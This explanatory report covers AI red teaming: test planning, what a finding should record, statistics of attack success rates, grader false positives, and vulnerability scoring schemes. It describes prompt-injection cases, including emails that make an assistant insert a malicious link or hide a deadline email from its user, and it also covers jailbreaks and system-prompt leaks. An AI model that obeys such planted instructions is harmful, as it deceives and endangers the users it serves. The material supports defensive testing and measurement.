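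The testers may also know the likely fix. Ren and colleagues found that companies often expected red teamers to propose mitigations as well as find problems. One participant described a working day of researching new threats, then simulating attacks, then suggesting improvements to other departments. Another said her team told colleagues where and how to fix the problems it found.

The value of this advice depends on the weakness. A tester who finds an outdated copy of FFmpeg practically knows the fix already, which is to update it, and has no good reason to withhold it. But someone who gets past a model's safety training by overlaying text on an image may know no more than anyone else about how to retrain the model.

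In established cybersecurity practice, testers stay involved after reporting a vulnerability. According to Sinha and colleagues, the red team has to demonstrate the vulnerability and argue fairly for how much risk it poses. The organisation that owns the system then works with the red team to develop mitigations. This gives testers a say in the risk assessment but not the power to decide. It also fits NIST's rule against advocacy, which stops assessors from taking the side of the organisation that hires them but doesn't stop them from pressing an unwelcome finding.

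A finding can also fail to reach people who need it. Sinha and colleagues cite researchers who found a way to extract training data from a language model and told OpenAI, which fixed it. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this, but the example does not show whether anyone at Google had read about the flaw and decided not to act on it. People often complain that reports go unread, but Ren and colleagues do not count how many reports lead to nothing, so the size of the problem is hard to estimate.

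More contact also has drawbacks. Ren and colleagues report that companies often negotiate test plans with developers and clients, and that defence teams sometimes review the planned categories of attack in advance and then strengthen the system against them. Managers push the testers to try something new, and the testers spend less time working through known weaknesses thoroughly. One manager told a red team to skip strategies already documented online, since the engineers would have fixed those.

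Warning defenders about attacks before a test helps users if it leads to a defence that works generally. But if the defenders block only the examples they have seen, the system will do well in the test but remain vulnerable to small variations on them. Testers should probably tell defenders about categories of attack early, though they can keep the specific attacks to themselves until the test.

Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, while changes are still easy to make and testers look less like saboteurs. This would bring testers and developers closer together, although the study's interviews suggest that closeness can make testers less imaginative. Ren and colleagues propose bringing in people from outside the organisation for fresh ideas.

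### Choosing a target means ranking the risks

Even a tester who never speaks to the system's owner has to rank the risks. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect their harm-first approach to produce findings tied to real risks, but the tester must estimate what could go wrong and how bad it would be before any attack takes place.

Sinha and colleagues recommend a more formal version called structured threat modelling. The red team describes the goals, resources and usual methods of particular attackers. It bases these profiles on intelligence about real attacks and on records from the system, and updates them often. It then chooses targets by weighing the size of each risk against the likelihood that somebody would exploit it. An organisation later uses the same two factors, consequences and likelihood, to assess the findings.

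Which attacker the red team imitates can change the whole test. Suppose the team has two weeks with the email assistant. If it imitates a fraud gang, it will look for low-effort attacks that work on many people, such as a hidden instruction that adds a false payment link to a summary. If it imitates a rival company that wants confidential drafts, it may spend both weeks on a single attempt to make the assistant leak a document. The two reports could have no findings in common, and neither would show that the other attacker would fail.

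Threat modelling can also rule out attacks that look impressive but matter little. Sinha and colleagues point to criticism of research on jailbreaks that gain the attacker almost nothing, because the model produces forbidden material that anyone could find through a web search. They support threat modelling with argument and the record of cybersecurity, but offer no experiment in which teams with a threat model found more serious flaws than teams without one.

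Someone else can make the ranking for the testers, but this isn't necessarily an improvement. One participant in the study by Ren and colleagues tested whether prompts could make a government chatbot repeat terms from a list of four to five thousand sensitive ones, which government agencies and monitoring firms had compiled. At a social media platform, four people divided a similar list among themselves and discussed only the words on it. An engineer at a shopping company said her employer aimed to be the second-least compliant firm in the industry, since regulators would go after the worst. Testers given a list by such an employer would learn much more about what the regulator punishes than about what might hurt customers.

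The owner should supply facts about the business, and the testers should keep some freedom to try attacks the owner considers unlikely. A written record of the threats the team considered and rejected would help later readers, who might otherwise assume that a missing finding means there is no problem. Sinha and colleagues also allow for speculative attackers, especially in research, because threat intelligence only describes attacks somebody has already noticed.

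### Putting attackers and defenders together

Many security teams use a middle course called purple teaming, in which attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) work together. With the email assistant, an attacker might send a malicious message while a defender watches the logs. The defender adds a filter, and the attacker tries a variation the same afternoon. The defenders see near misses that a report would leave out, and the attackers learn which fixes are practical.

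Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a related method, the break-fix cycle, in which an organisation alternates between red teaming and mitigation until the system resists a wide range of attacks. Microsoft used it for the safety training of its Phi-3 language models. Because a mitigation can introduce a new risk, they suggest that continuous purple teaming may raise the cost of an attack more than a single round of testing would, but they do not compare the two on the same system.

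Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also want a dedicated blue team to work with the red team from development until the system's retirement. They argue that an organisation must track the problems that testers find, rank them by risk, mitigate them and check that the fixes cause no new problems. Without this follow-up, they write, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". They also want knowledge of how people use the system to flow back to the testers and shape the next tests.

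Majumdar and colleagues argue from principle and from the history of red teaming, without data on organisations that do or don't close the loop. The weather system from the interviews is the sort of case they have in mind. The testers found a serious flaw, and their managers responded by stopping the attacks. But a test can be worthwhile even if no repair follows, and they say that organisations need not address every risk that a red team identifies. If the risk owner understands the finding and accepts the risk, the test has served its purpose, and closing the loop requires only a record of that decision.

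Joint work can't replace every separate test. Defenders who know an attack is coming will watch the logs more carefully than usual, so a purple team exercise provides little evidence of whether they would notice a real intruder. After several rounds, the attackers have also helped to design the defences, so somebody else should carry out the final test by the standard NIST applies to assessors.

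## What must a finding contain before others can judge it?

A written finding can give someone who wasn't there enough information to check the claim, compare the test with a real deployment and repeat the attack, even though it can't include everything the tester learned. If the target is a language model, that person also needs to know how often the attack works and who or what decided that it had worked.

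### The contents of a finding

Bullwinkel and colleagues' format for describing an attack has no separate heading for the number of attempts or for whether anybody noticed it. In their case study of the image attack, they report only that the model "often" complied, which is too vague for a risk owner to estimate a likelihood.

A fuller finding for the email assistant might contain the following (the details are invented).

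| Item | Example entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Assistant 2.3, with the supplier's model as of May 4 | To check whether the same software and model are still running |
| Configuration | Standard developer instructions, temperature 0.7, link filter off | To compare the test with the live settings |
| Preconditions | The user asks for a summary while the email is in the inbox | To judge how often the situation arises |
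| Attacker access | Can send email from outside; can't see the summaries | To work out who could carry out the attack |
| Steps to reproduce | Full text of the email and of the user's request | To repeat the attack |
| Success criterion | The attacker's link appears in the summary and is clickable | To agree or disagree that the attack worked |
| Attempts | 50 with the same email, each in a fresh session; 3 successes | To estimate how often it works |
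| Observed effect | The link appeared; nobody clicked it and no data left the system | To separate what happened from what might follow |
| Detection | Normal monitoring on; no alert; the summary looked ordinary | To judge whether defenders could respond in time |
| Logs | Inputs, outputs and timestamps for all 50 attempts | To check the count, including the failures |

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. A finding should include it because the same email can have a different success rate at a different temperature. The finding should also include the model's version because a supplier can change a model without telling its customers.

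A finding should state what access the attacker had, which is easy to leave out and can completely change what the result means. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in emails, files and web pages. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the conversation before writing their attacks, and they knew exactly which action they had to provoke. A real scammer would seldom have either advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange rather than a forecast of real incidents.

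One of their scenarios also shows why a finding should record who noticed the attack. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing message contains instructions for the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline. Most agent products keep a record of the agent's actions, but it is usually too long and complicated for a user to inspect.

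Testers should therefore report separately whether the user could see anything wrong, whether the monitoring raised an alert and whether anybody acted on it. They should also report whether the monitoring was running normally. If they had the alarms turned down, the absence of an alert is no evidence that defenders would miss a real attack.

### Deciding what counts as success

In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program compared the agent's actions with the target action, such as marking a particular email as read. A language model then scored the agent's visible answer from 0 to 10 on criteria that always included whether it hid the attack, and the answer had to score above 7. The first check is hard to dispute, but the second depends on a threshold that the organisers chose from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune on the new data.

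Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a flawed success criterion. A published study tested whether models would answer 160 supposedly forbidden requests, but one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the suppliers' policies forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues also reviewed the ten requests about political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would be harmless. The study reported success rates above 80% for this category on two OpenAI models. A reader who saw that figure without the requests would think the models much less safe than the evidence shows.

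Even with a sound criterion, averaging results over different effects can hide how often each one occurred. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent on five malicious tasks. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. The mildest task was to send an innocuous email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. Stealing the files succeeded less often than average but would do far more damage than the innocuous email. The agent ran on a 2024 model, so the percentages are out of date, but the reason for reporting each effect separately still applies.

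### Three successes in fifty attempts

Suppose the tester sends the email assistant the same malicious email 50 times and the link appears in 3 of the summaries. The measured attack success rate is 3/50, or 6%. But 50 attempts is a small sample, so the true rate, which the tester would approach by repeating the attack indefinitely, could be quite different.

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates. The simplest textbook formula gives 6% plus or minus about 6.6 percentage points, and so includes negative rates, which are impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem and works better for small samples and rare successes. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are

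[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.06 and n = 50, this gives about 2% to 16%, so the attack might work on anywhere from one email in fifty to one in six.

A scammer can send the email many times. For K independent attempts, each with the same probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

At a 6% success rate, an attacker with 20 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%. Across the Wilson interval for the rate, this probability ranges from about a third to about 97%.

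A test with no successes is easy to misread. If an attack's true success rate were 5.8%, a tester would still see 50 failures in a row about one time in twenty, since 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05. Fifty failures therefore can't rule out a true rate of nearly 6% at the one-sided 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with 20 attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Readers can work this out if the tester reports "0 of 50", but not from "the attack did not work".

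### When attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, practically all of the attacks would have succeeded at least once. The attacks probably had very different success rates, and repetition adds little when an attack nearly always or almost never works.

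Suppose, as an extreme case, that the malicious email always works in the 6% of mailboxes where the link filter is off and never works elsewhere. The average rate is still 6%, but an attacker who sends 20 emails to one randomly chosen mailbox has only a 6% chance of success. If the attacker instead sends one email to each of 20 randomly chosen mailboxes, the chance of reaching at least one vulnerable mailbox is again about 71%. The same test result can therefore mean a small risk to any one employee and a large risk to the company.

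Temperature has a similar effect. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models and sampled 49 answers at each of 49 settings. The average success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at most settings. At higher temperatures, however, more of the requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and repeated attempts soon make at least one success likely. At temperature zero, by contrast, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so 50 repetitions of one email may give the tester little more information than a single attempt. A Wilson interval based on all 50 would then be much too narrow.

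Attackers also learn from failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute designed new attacks for the model they were testing. On tasks they had not used to develop the attacks, the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. Defenders can make later attempts less likely to succeed by blocking a sender after the first suspicious message. The tester should record in the finding whether they repeated one email or tried 50 different ones, because readers can't calculate that afterwards.

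### One attempt or the best of many

Researchers sometimes count an attack as successful if any one of many attempts works. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported 89% success for one jailbreaking method and 31% for another. The study's researchers had generated 392 answers to each request with the first method and picked the most promising one, but had generated only one answer with the second. If each answer had just a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent answers would succeed about 98% of the time, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

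Chouldechova and colleagues also put the 160 requests to a Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model. The two figures came from different graders and aren't strictly comparable, but repeated attempts alone seem to account for much of the success that looked like the result of sophisticated jailbreaks.

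The total number of attempts can be ambiguous too. Participants in the prompt injection competition made 271,588 attempts, looked at the results and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. The judges accepted 8,648, which is 3.2% of the attempts but 12.8% of the submissions, and a report could give either figure as the success rate. Dziemian and colleagues use attempts, which seems better for estimating an attacker's effort. However, the resulting rate leaves out any successful attack that a participant didn't submit.

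### False positives from scanners and graders

A person can read 50 summaries in a few minutes, but a scanner may produce thousands of answers, so testers let software decide which attacks succeeded. Some scanners look for fixed words or patterns, and others ask a language model to grade each answer. Both methods produce false positives, where the software counts a failed attack as a success, and false negatives, where it misses a successful one.

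Garak, a widely used open-source scanner, grades answers mostly by fixed rules. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) put its error rate in detecting successful attacks at up to 37%. In *When Scanners Lie* (2026), Erez, Hofman and colleagues ran a later version against three models and had a language model regrade the answers. The two graders disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six, where the result depended largely on the choice of grader.

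To find out which grader was right in the 22 disputed categories, Erez and colleagues used a second language model as a referee. It agreed with Garak's own graders 72% of the time and with the first language model 89% of the time. The referee matched one human, the paper's first author, on 93% of 200 samples, and most of its errors were false positives. Garak's rules did better than the first language model in four of the 22 categories, so replacing every rule with a model would make some results worse.

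*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four graders with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three small general-purpose language models raised fewer false alarms overall but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. Gao used one short, untuned set of instructions, which may explain some of the misses. The results still show that a low attack success rate can come from a poor grader rather than a safe system.

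Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the effect of such errors. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the grader catches and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate is

r = t × a + f × (1 − a)

If an attack rarely works, most answers are harmless, so even a modest f greatly inflates the reported success rate. Gao's figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. With the same error rates, it would report a success rate of about 21% for an attack that actually succeeds 6% of the time. Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the share of flagged answers that were actually harmful, which was 0.835 in this data. That would still give about 17%, because the 0.835 comes from a collection in which nearly half the answers were harmful. Testers would have to measure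 this share again on their own results.

The same grader can also make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly. It reports 60% for one and 46% for the other, because its errors are mostly false positives on the first and mostly false negatives on the second. Different graders can also disagree about the same model. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, two recent graders gave success rates that differed by about 30% on each of two models.

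The more times an attack is tried, the more likely a grader is to wrongly count it as a success. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 300 harmless answers about 95% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses 6,642 human labels for answers to attacks on four models. Some of the attacks involved up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

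The graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were on average only slightly better than chance at telling harmful answers from harmless ones. The researchers labelled only answers that an earlier grader had already flagged, which left out the many obvious refusals, so the result doesn't mean that graders would be wrong about half of all answers. But flagged answers are what end up in findings, so the result is a strong reason for people to check them. Having several graders vote didn't solve the problem, because they were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

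For the email assistant, the manual check that the Japan AI Safety Institute calls for would mean reading the three flagged summaries and repeating the attack. A tester who wants to report a rate should also read a sample of the answers the grader passed, because checking only the flagged ones removes false positives but misses false negatives. Where a program can test the effect directly, for example by checking whether a file has moved, the tester may not need a grader.

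### Standards for reporting

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) studied six public cases of AI red teaming, including the tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. It found no standard for what testers should report. Only three of the cases came with public examples of the harmful behaviour. Details of the fixes were often missing, so outsiders could rarely tell whether the developers had dealt with the problems. Some secrecy was reasonable, because a published attack can help an attacker. Cost figures carry little of that risk, but none of the six cases gave them in full.

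Feffer and colleagues responded with a list of questions for each phase of a test. Before the test starts, the organisation should settle which version of the model it is testing, which safeguards are in place, which vulnerability the testers are looking for, how much risk is acceptable and what will count as success. They also ask whether others could reproduce the test. During the test, the questions cover the testers' time, computing power, instructions and access to the model.

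The question "Who is in charge of implementing the mitigation?" appears among the questions for after the test, but an organisation would do better to answer it beforehand. Otherwise the testers may finish a careful report that nobody is responsible for acting on.

Public bodies have since provided some of what others need to judge a finding, as the Japanese guide did for the testers' results report. CAISI has published its improvements to AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated workplaces for testing agents, and Dziemian and colleagues have released the competition's test environment. Two organisations that use the same environment at least share a definition of success for its scenarios, though each still has to record its own configuration and monitoring.

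Practice remains uneven. In January 2026, Chouldechova and colleagues still found that published definitions of attack success rates were often ambiguous and that the code for calculating them was often missing. They had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier ones lacked the necessary detail. MeriTalk reports that NIST has asked companies how they measure the security of AI agents while it develops its own guidelines and evaluation methods.

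## How does a finding become a risk rating and a place in the queue?

The tester who got 3 successes in 50 attempts against the email assistant measured an attack success rate of 6%. Somebody must also estimate how often attackers will try and how much harm each success would do before that finding can be expressed as a risk. Somebody must then compare the risk, and the work of reducing it, with everything else in the queue to decide when engineers should deal with it. The tester can supply the success rate but seldom has the information needed for the other steps.

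### One finding in two deployments

The most direct way to combine these numbers is to calculate an expected loss:

expected loss per year = attempts per year × attack success rate × cost of each success

Suppose two companies run identical copies of the email assistant. At the first, the assistant can only read mail, so after a successful attack an employee sees a malicious link and the security staff spend a few hours cleaning up. At the second, it can also send mail and reach the payroll system. The figures below are invented.

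| | Reads mail only | Sends mail and reaches payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 200 |
| Attack success rate | 6% | 6% |
| Successes per year | 12 | 12 |
| Cost of each success | $500 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $6,000 | $600,000 |

The tester would write the same finding for both companies, but the risk differs a hundredfold.

None of these inputs is precise. The success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 16%, which puts the second company's expected loss between $200,000 and $1.6 million if the other two inputs are right, and they probably aren't. The company can count the malicious emails its filters caught last year, but not the ones they missed, and it may never have had a payroll theft from which to estimate the cost. If the estimates of attempts and cost could each be four times too high or too low, the expected loss ranges from $12,500 to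 more than $25 million. The extremes are unlikely, because all three inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction, but the $600,000 figure should be presented as a rough estimate.

The comparison between the two companies is more reliable than either total. An error in the success rate affects both equally, so the hundredfold gap depends mainly on the difference in cost. Attackers who learned about the payroll connection would probably try harder, which would widen the gap.

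The calculation also assumes that nothing changes during the year. A company that noticed it had lost $50,000 through its email assistant would probably switch the assistant off long before the twelfth theft. An expected loss is also an average. A 1% chance of losing $60 million in a year has the same expected loss of $600,000, but that loss could bankrupt a company that would survive twelve losses of $50,000. The risk owner therefore needs to see the worst plausible loss as well as the average.

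### Scoring severity with CVSS

Most security teams start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, rather than estimating a dollar loss for each finding. CVSS belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit, whose *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* divides the scoring between a product's maker and its customers.

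The product's maker sets the Base metrics, which cover whether the attack works over a network, how complex it is, what privileges it needs, whether a user has to take some action, and how badly it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score describes a reasonable worst case with no defences in place, because the maker can't know how every customer has set up the product.

Customers can then add a Threat metric, which records whether a working exploit exists, and Environmental metrics, which describe their own deployment. If they leave the Threat metric blank, the calculation assumes attackers have a working exploit. According to FIRST, only 3% to 5% of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities have known exploits, so this default overstates the danger of most of them.

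FIRST gives the example of a flaw with a Base score of 9.3 that lets an attacker take complete control of a device over a network. A customer who keeps the device behind a firewall can lower the score to 8.7. An intrusion prevention system that recognises the attack brings it down to 7.7. If the device also runs only at certain times, so that the attacker can't always reach it, the score stays at 7.7, although the customer is presumably safer. FIRST recommends that customers check that a defence works before they lower the score for it, and suggests that management might approve the change.

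FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* introduces labels that show which metrics a score uses. A "CVSS-B" score uses only the Base metrics, while a "CVSS-BTE" score also includes the Threat and Environmental metrics. A manager who receives a CVSS-B score of 9.3 therefore knows the vulnerability's severity but still has to assess the risk.

CVSS fits language models badly because none of its metrics is a success rate. The closest is attack complexity, where FIRST's guide places defences that make exploitation unreliable, and it has only two values, low and high. The older version 3.1, which many databases still use, shows how little this metric can do:

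exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Low complexity counts as 0.77 and high complexity as 0.44, so rating an attack's complexity as high instead of low cuts its exploitability score by 43%. But an injection that works on 90% of attempts is 90 times as reliable as one that works on 1%.

### Predicting whether anyone will attack

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a published vulnerability within the next 30 days. A CVSS Base score doesn't include an estimate of likelihood. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the EPSS machine-learning model draws on more than 1,000 data points, including social media activity and the development of attack tools. The paper puts the share of vulnerabilities that attackers ever exploit at 2% to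 7%, so a company that can identify those in advance could save a lot of work.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes a version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) to which more than 170 experts contributed. It was 82% better than earlier versions at distinguishing the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited from the rest. In *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, Jacobs (2025) announced the next version on March 17, 2025, and mentioned evidence of attackers exploiting around 12,000 vulnerabilities every month.

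EPSS can score only vulnerabilities that have a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. Flaws like the outdated copy of FFmpeg that Microsoft's red team found in a video application have one, but a prompt injection in a company's own email assistant usually doesn't, because it is specific to that company's set-up. For such findings, the company itself has to estimate the likelihood of exploitation from its logs and from reports of similar attacks.

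Even where EPSS gives a probability, it covers exploitation anywhere in the world. A probability of 90% means that somebody will very likely attack some system with this flaw in the next month, but a company can infer little from it about its own odds. EPSS also leaves out the damage an attack would do, so the email reader and the payroll assistant would get the same probability.

### Choosing an action without a score

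Nobody can tell what to do from a score of 7.7. Al Haddad and colleagues observe that analysts often rely on a fixed threshold, such as 7.0, which is little help when many vulnerabilities exceed it. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) avoids the problem by replacing the score with a decision tree. CERT/CC dates the first version to 2019, the year after it criticised CVSS.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which developed SSVC with Carnegie Mellon University, has its own version of the tree for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. According to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, an analyst considers five things:

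- whether attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability
- how much control or information a successful attack would give them
- whether they could automate the attack
- how far the organisation's essential work depends on the affected system
- what harm the public could suffer

The answers lead to one of four actions. "Track" means that the organisation watches the vulnerability and fixes it on the normal schedule. "Track*" is the same, except that the vulnerability has features that may need closer monitoring, in CISA's wording as The CyberWire reports it. "Attend" means that the organisation takes further action, such as adding a defence. "Act" means that its leaders get involved and the vulnerability is fixed as soon as possible.

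For the email assistant, the tester could report that a demonstration exists and that an attacker could easily automate it. Those answers would be the same at both companies, but the damage to each company's work would differ, and only somebody who knows what the assistant does there can judge it. For this reason, CISA's public dataset of SSVC assessments, which held 45,621 records in November 2024, leaves out the effect on an organisation's mission. To use the data, Al Haddad and colleagues had to invent three organisations: a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre.

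SSVC has less false precision than a dollar estimate built on guesses, and its reasoning is easier to explain to a manager. But it doesn't account for success rate either. An injection that worked once in 50 attempts could produce the same answers as one that worked every time. And when two findings both end in "Act", somebody still has to decide which to handle first.

### Ratings written for AI systems

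Microsoft sorts security flaws by severity using a guide called the "bug bar". Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to it for machine-learning systems, and Microsoft has rated flaws in those systems separately since. Microsoft (2023) published a classification meant to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common basis for discussing the impact of reported vulnerabilities.

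In the November 2024 version of the table, Microsoft rates prompt injection by its effect and how much the victim has to do. An injection that steals another user's data, or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, is "Critical" if it needs no action from the victim and "Important" if it needs one or more clicks. If the attacker can only influence the text the model produces, Microsoft treats the case as a content issue and assesses it separately.

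The malicious link in the email summary would probably be "Important" if clicking on it led to stolen data. The payroll version would be "Critical" if the assistant acted on incoming mail by itself. If the user first had to ask for a summary, the engineers would have to decide whether that request counts as user interaction. Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is, but the table has no column for a success rate and gives no rule for combining the two.

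For other attacks, the rating depends on how secret the information is. Copying a model by studying its answers is "Critical" if the model is confidential and "Low" if it is public. Poisoning a model's training data is "Critical" if other users see the results and "Low" if only the attacker does. This is a sensible way to account for the deployment, but a tester who doesn't know how the company classifies its data can't finish the rating.

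The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, takes a more mathematical approach. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is for agents, meaning AI systems that take actions with tools. Version 0.8 came out on March 19, 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The idea, as OWASP explains it, is that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw more dangerous. The assessor begins with a CVSS version 4.0 Base score and adds an uplift:

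uplift = (10 − CVSS Base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS Base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum covers ten properties of the agent, such as whether it acts without human approval, what tools it has, and whether it remembers earlier sessions. The assessor scores each property 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor runs from 1 for weak or missing defences to 0.67 for strong ones tested under realistic conditions.

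Two of OWASP's examples have identical CVSS metrics except that the harm to confidentiality and integrity is low in one (Base score 2.1) and high in the other (7.4). If the two email assistants had these scores, the calculation might go as follows, again with invented factor values.

The assistant that only reads mail gets 0.5 each for its use of natural language, its use of context, its variable behaviour and its incomplete logs, and 0 for every other factor. Its factor sum is therefore 2, and its uplift is 7.9 × 0.2 × 0.97, or about 1.5. The final score is 3.6, which OWASP calls "Low". The payroll assistant gets 1 each for acting alone, for powerful tools and for letting natural language control them, which brings its factor sum to 4.5. Its uplift is 2.6 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 1.1, and its final score is 8.5, which is "High".

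The scores rank the two deployments correctly, but 8.5 is only about 2.4 times 3.6, while the expected losses differ by a factor of a hundred. OWASP warns that the scores rank risks but don't measure how much they differ. It tells assessors not to average scores, and to treat two scores in the same severity band as equal.

That advice points to a problem with using AIVSS to build a queue. In OWASP's ten worked examples, Base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, but after the uplift seven are rated "Critical" and three "High". The examples involve dangerous agents with weak defences, so ratings for ordinary findings should vary more. But a company with many powerful agents could easily end up with most of its findings tied at the top of the queue.

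AIVSS doesn't include the attack success rate either. One of its ten factors raises the score when an agent's behaviour varies more, even if that variation makes a particular attack fail most of the time. If the payroll assistant had strong defences, the mitigation factor would lower its score from 8.5 to 5.7, or "Medium". This gives the owner a reason to call the defences strong, so the assessor has reason to ask for evidence. OWASP describes the factor's 0.67 limit as a provisional value that its designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work.

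### Who supplies the inputs

Each method needs facts from the owner's side, although a well-briefed tester with access to the company's systems could collect some of them.

| Method | What testers or public sources can supply | What usually has to come from the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Attack success rate, reports of similar attacks | Attempts in its own logs, cost of each success |
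| CVSS | Base metrics, existence of a working exploit | Surrounding defences, importance of the data and of keeping the system running |
| EPSS | The probability itself | Whether the company uses the vulnerable component, and for what |
| SSVC | Known exploitation, ease of automation, technical impact | Effect on the organisation's work and on the public |
| Microsoft's classification | Type of attack, clicks needed | Secrecy of the data and the model, who sees the output |
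| OWASP's AIVSS | CVSS Base score, existence of a working exploit | The agent's actual permissions and memory, evidence that defences work |

OWASP divides responsibility for these inputs in much the same way. Developers explain how the agent works, security staff describe the existing controls, and system owners say how critical the agent is to the business and how much risk is acceptable. An assessor with expertise in both AI and security checks the inputs and interprets the result.

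The owner's facts can also be wrong. FIRST concedes that companies seldom have a complete and accurate record of their equipment, and thinks they should use what they have. An AI agent's list of permissions is probably the most important thing to check, since one forgotten connection to payroll would put the agent in the wrong column of the loss calculation.

### Weaknesses that only help other attacks

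Some vulnerabilities do no harm by themselves. Developers typically give a language model a system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't see. Attackers can often get the model to reveal it. Microsoft lists such leaks as "Not in scope" whatever the prompt contains. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for generative AI, treats them as a breach of confidentiality that could expose an organisation's strategy or proprietary methods.

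Microsoft's position is reasonable if developers assume that the prompt will leak and keep secrets out of it. However, a leaked prompt may also help an attacker write a better injection, and a rating for the leak alone would not include that risk. Similarly, the Microsoft red team's first injections revealed the internal functions that its later ones used.

One way to value such a weakness is to estimate how much it changes the next attack. Suppose that an attacker who has read the email assistant's system prompt succeeds 9% of the time instead of 6% (another invented figure). At the company with the payroll connection, the extra three percentage points are worth

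200 × 0.03 × $50,000 = $300,000 per year

if every attacker obtains the prompt. At the other company, the same leak adds only $3,000. In practice, testers could measure the difference by running the injection with and without knowledge of the prompt, although they would need far more than 50 attempts to detect such a small change reliably.

This value disappears if the company removes the payroll connection, because an attacker using the better injection could then steal little. The organisation therefore can't rate each finding separately and add up the results. If each finding included a note of the other attacks it helps, the owner could reconsider the group whenever engineers fix one of its findings. Without such a note, the leak is likely to stay at the bottom of the queue, because a rating based on direct harm would put it there.

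### How far raters agree

All these methods depend on people's judgements, which aren't very stable. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Wunder and colleagues in which 68% of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again. The participants had particular trouble with the attack vector and the privileges required, two of the more factual metrics. The 68% figure doesn't show how far the scores moved, and a small change in one metric might make no practical difference. But if people disagree with their own earlier ratings this often, a team shouldn't put much weight on a gap of a few tenths of a point between two findings.

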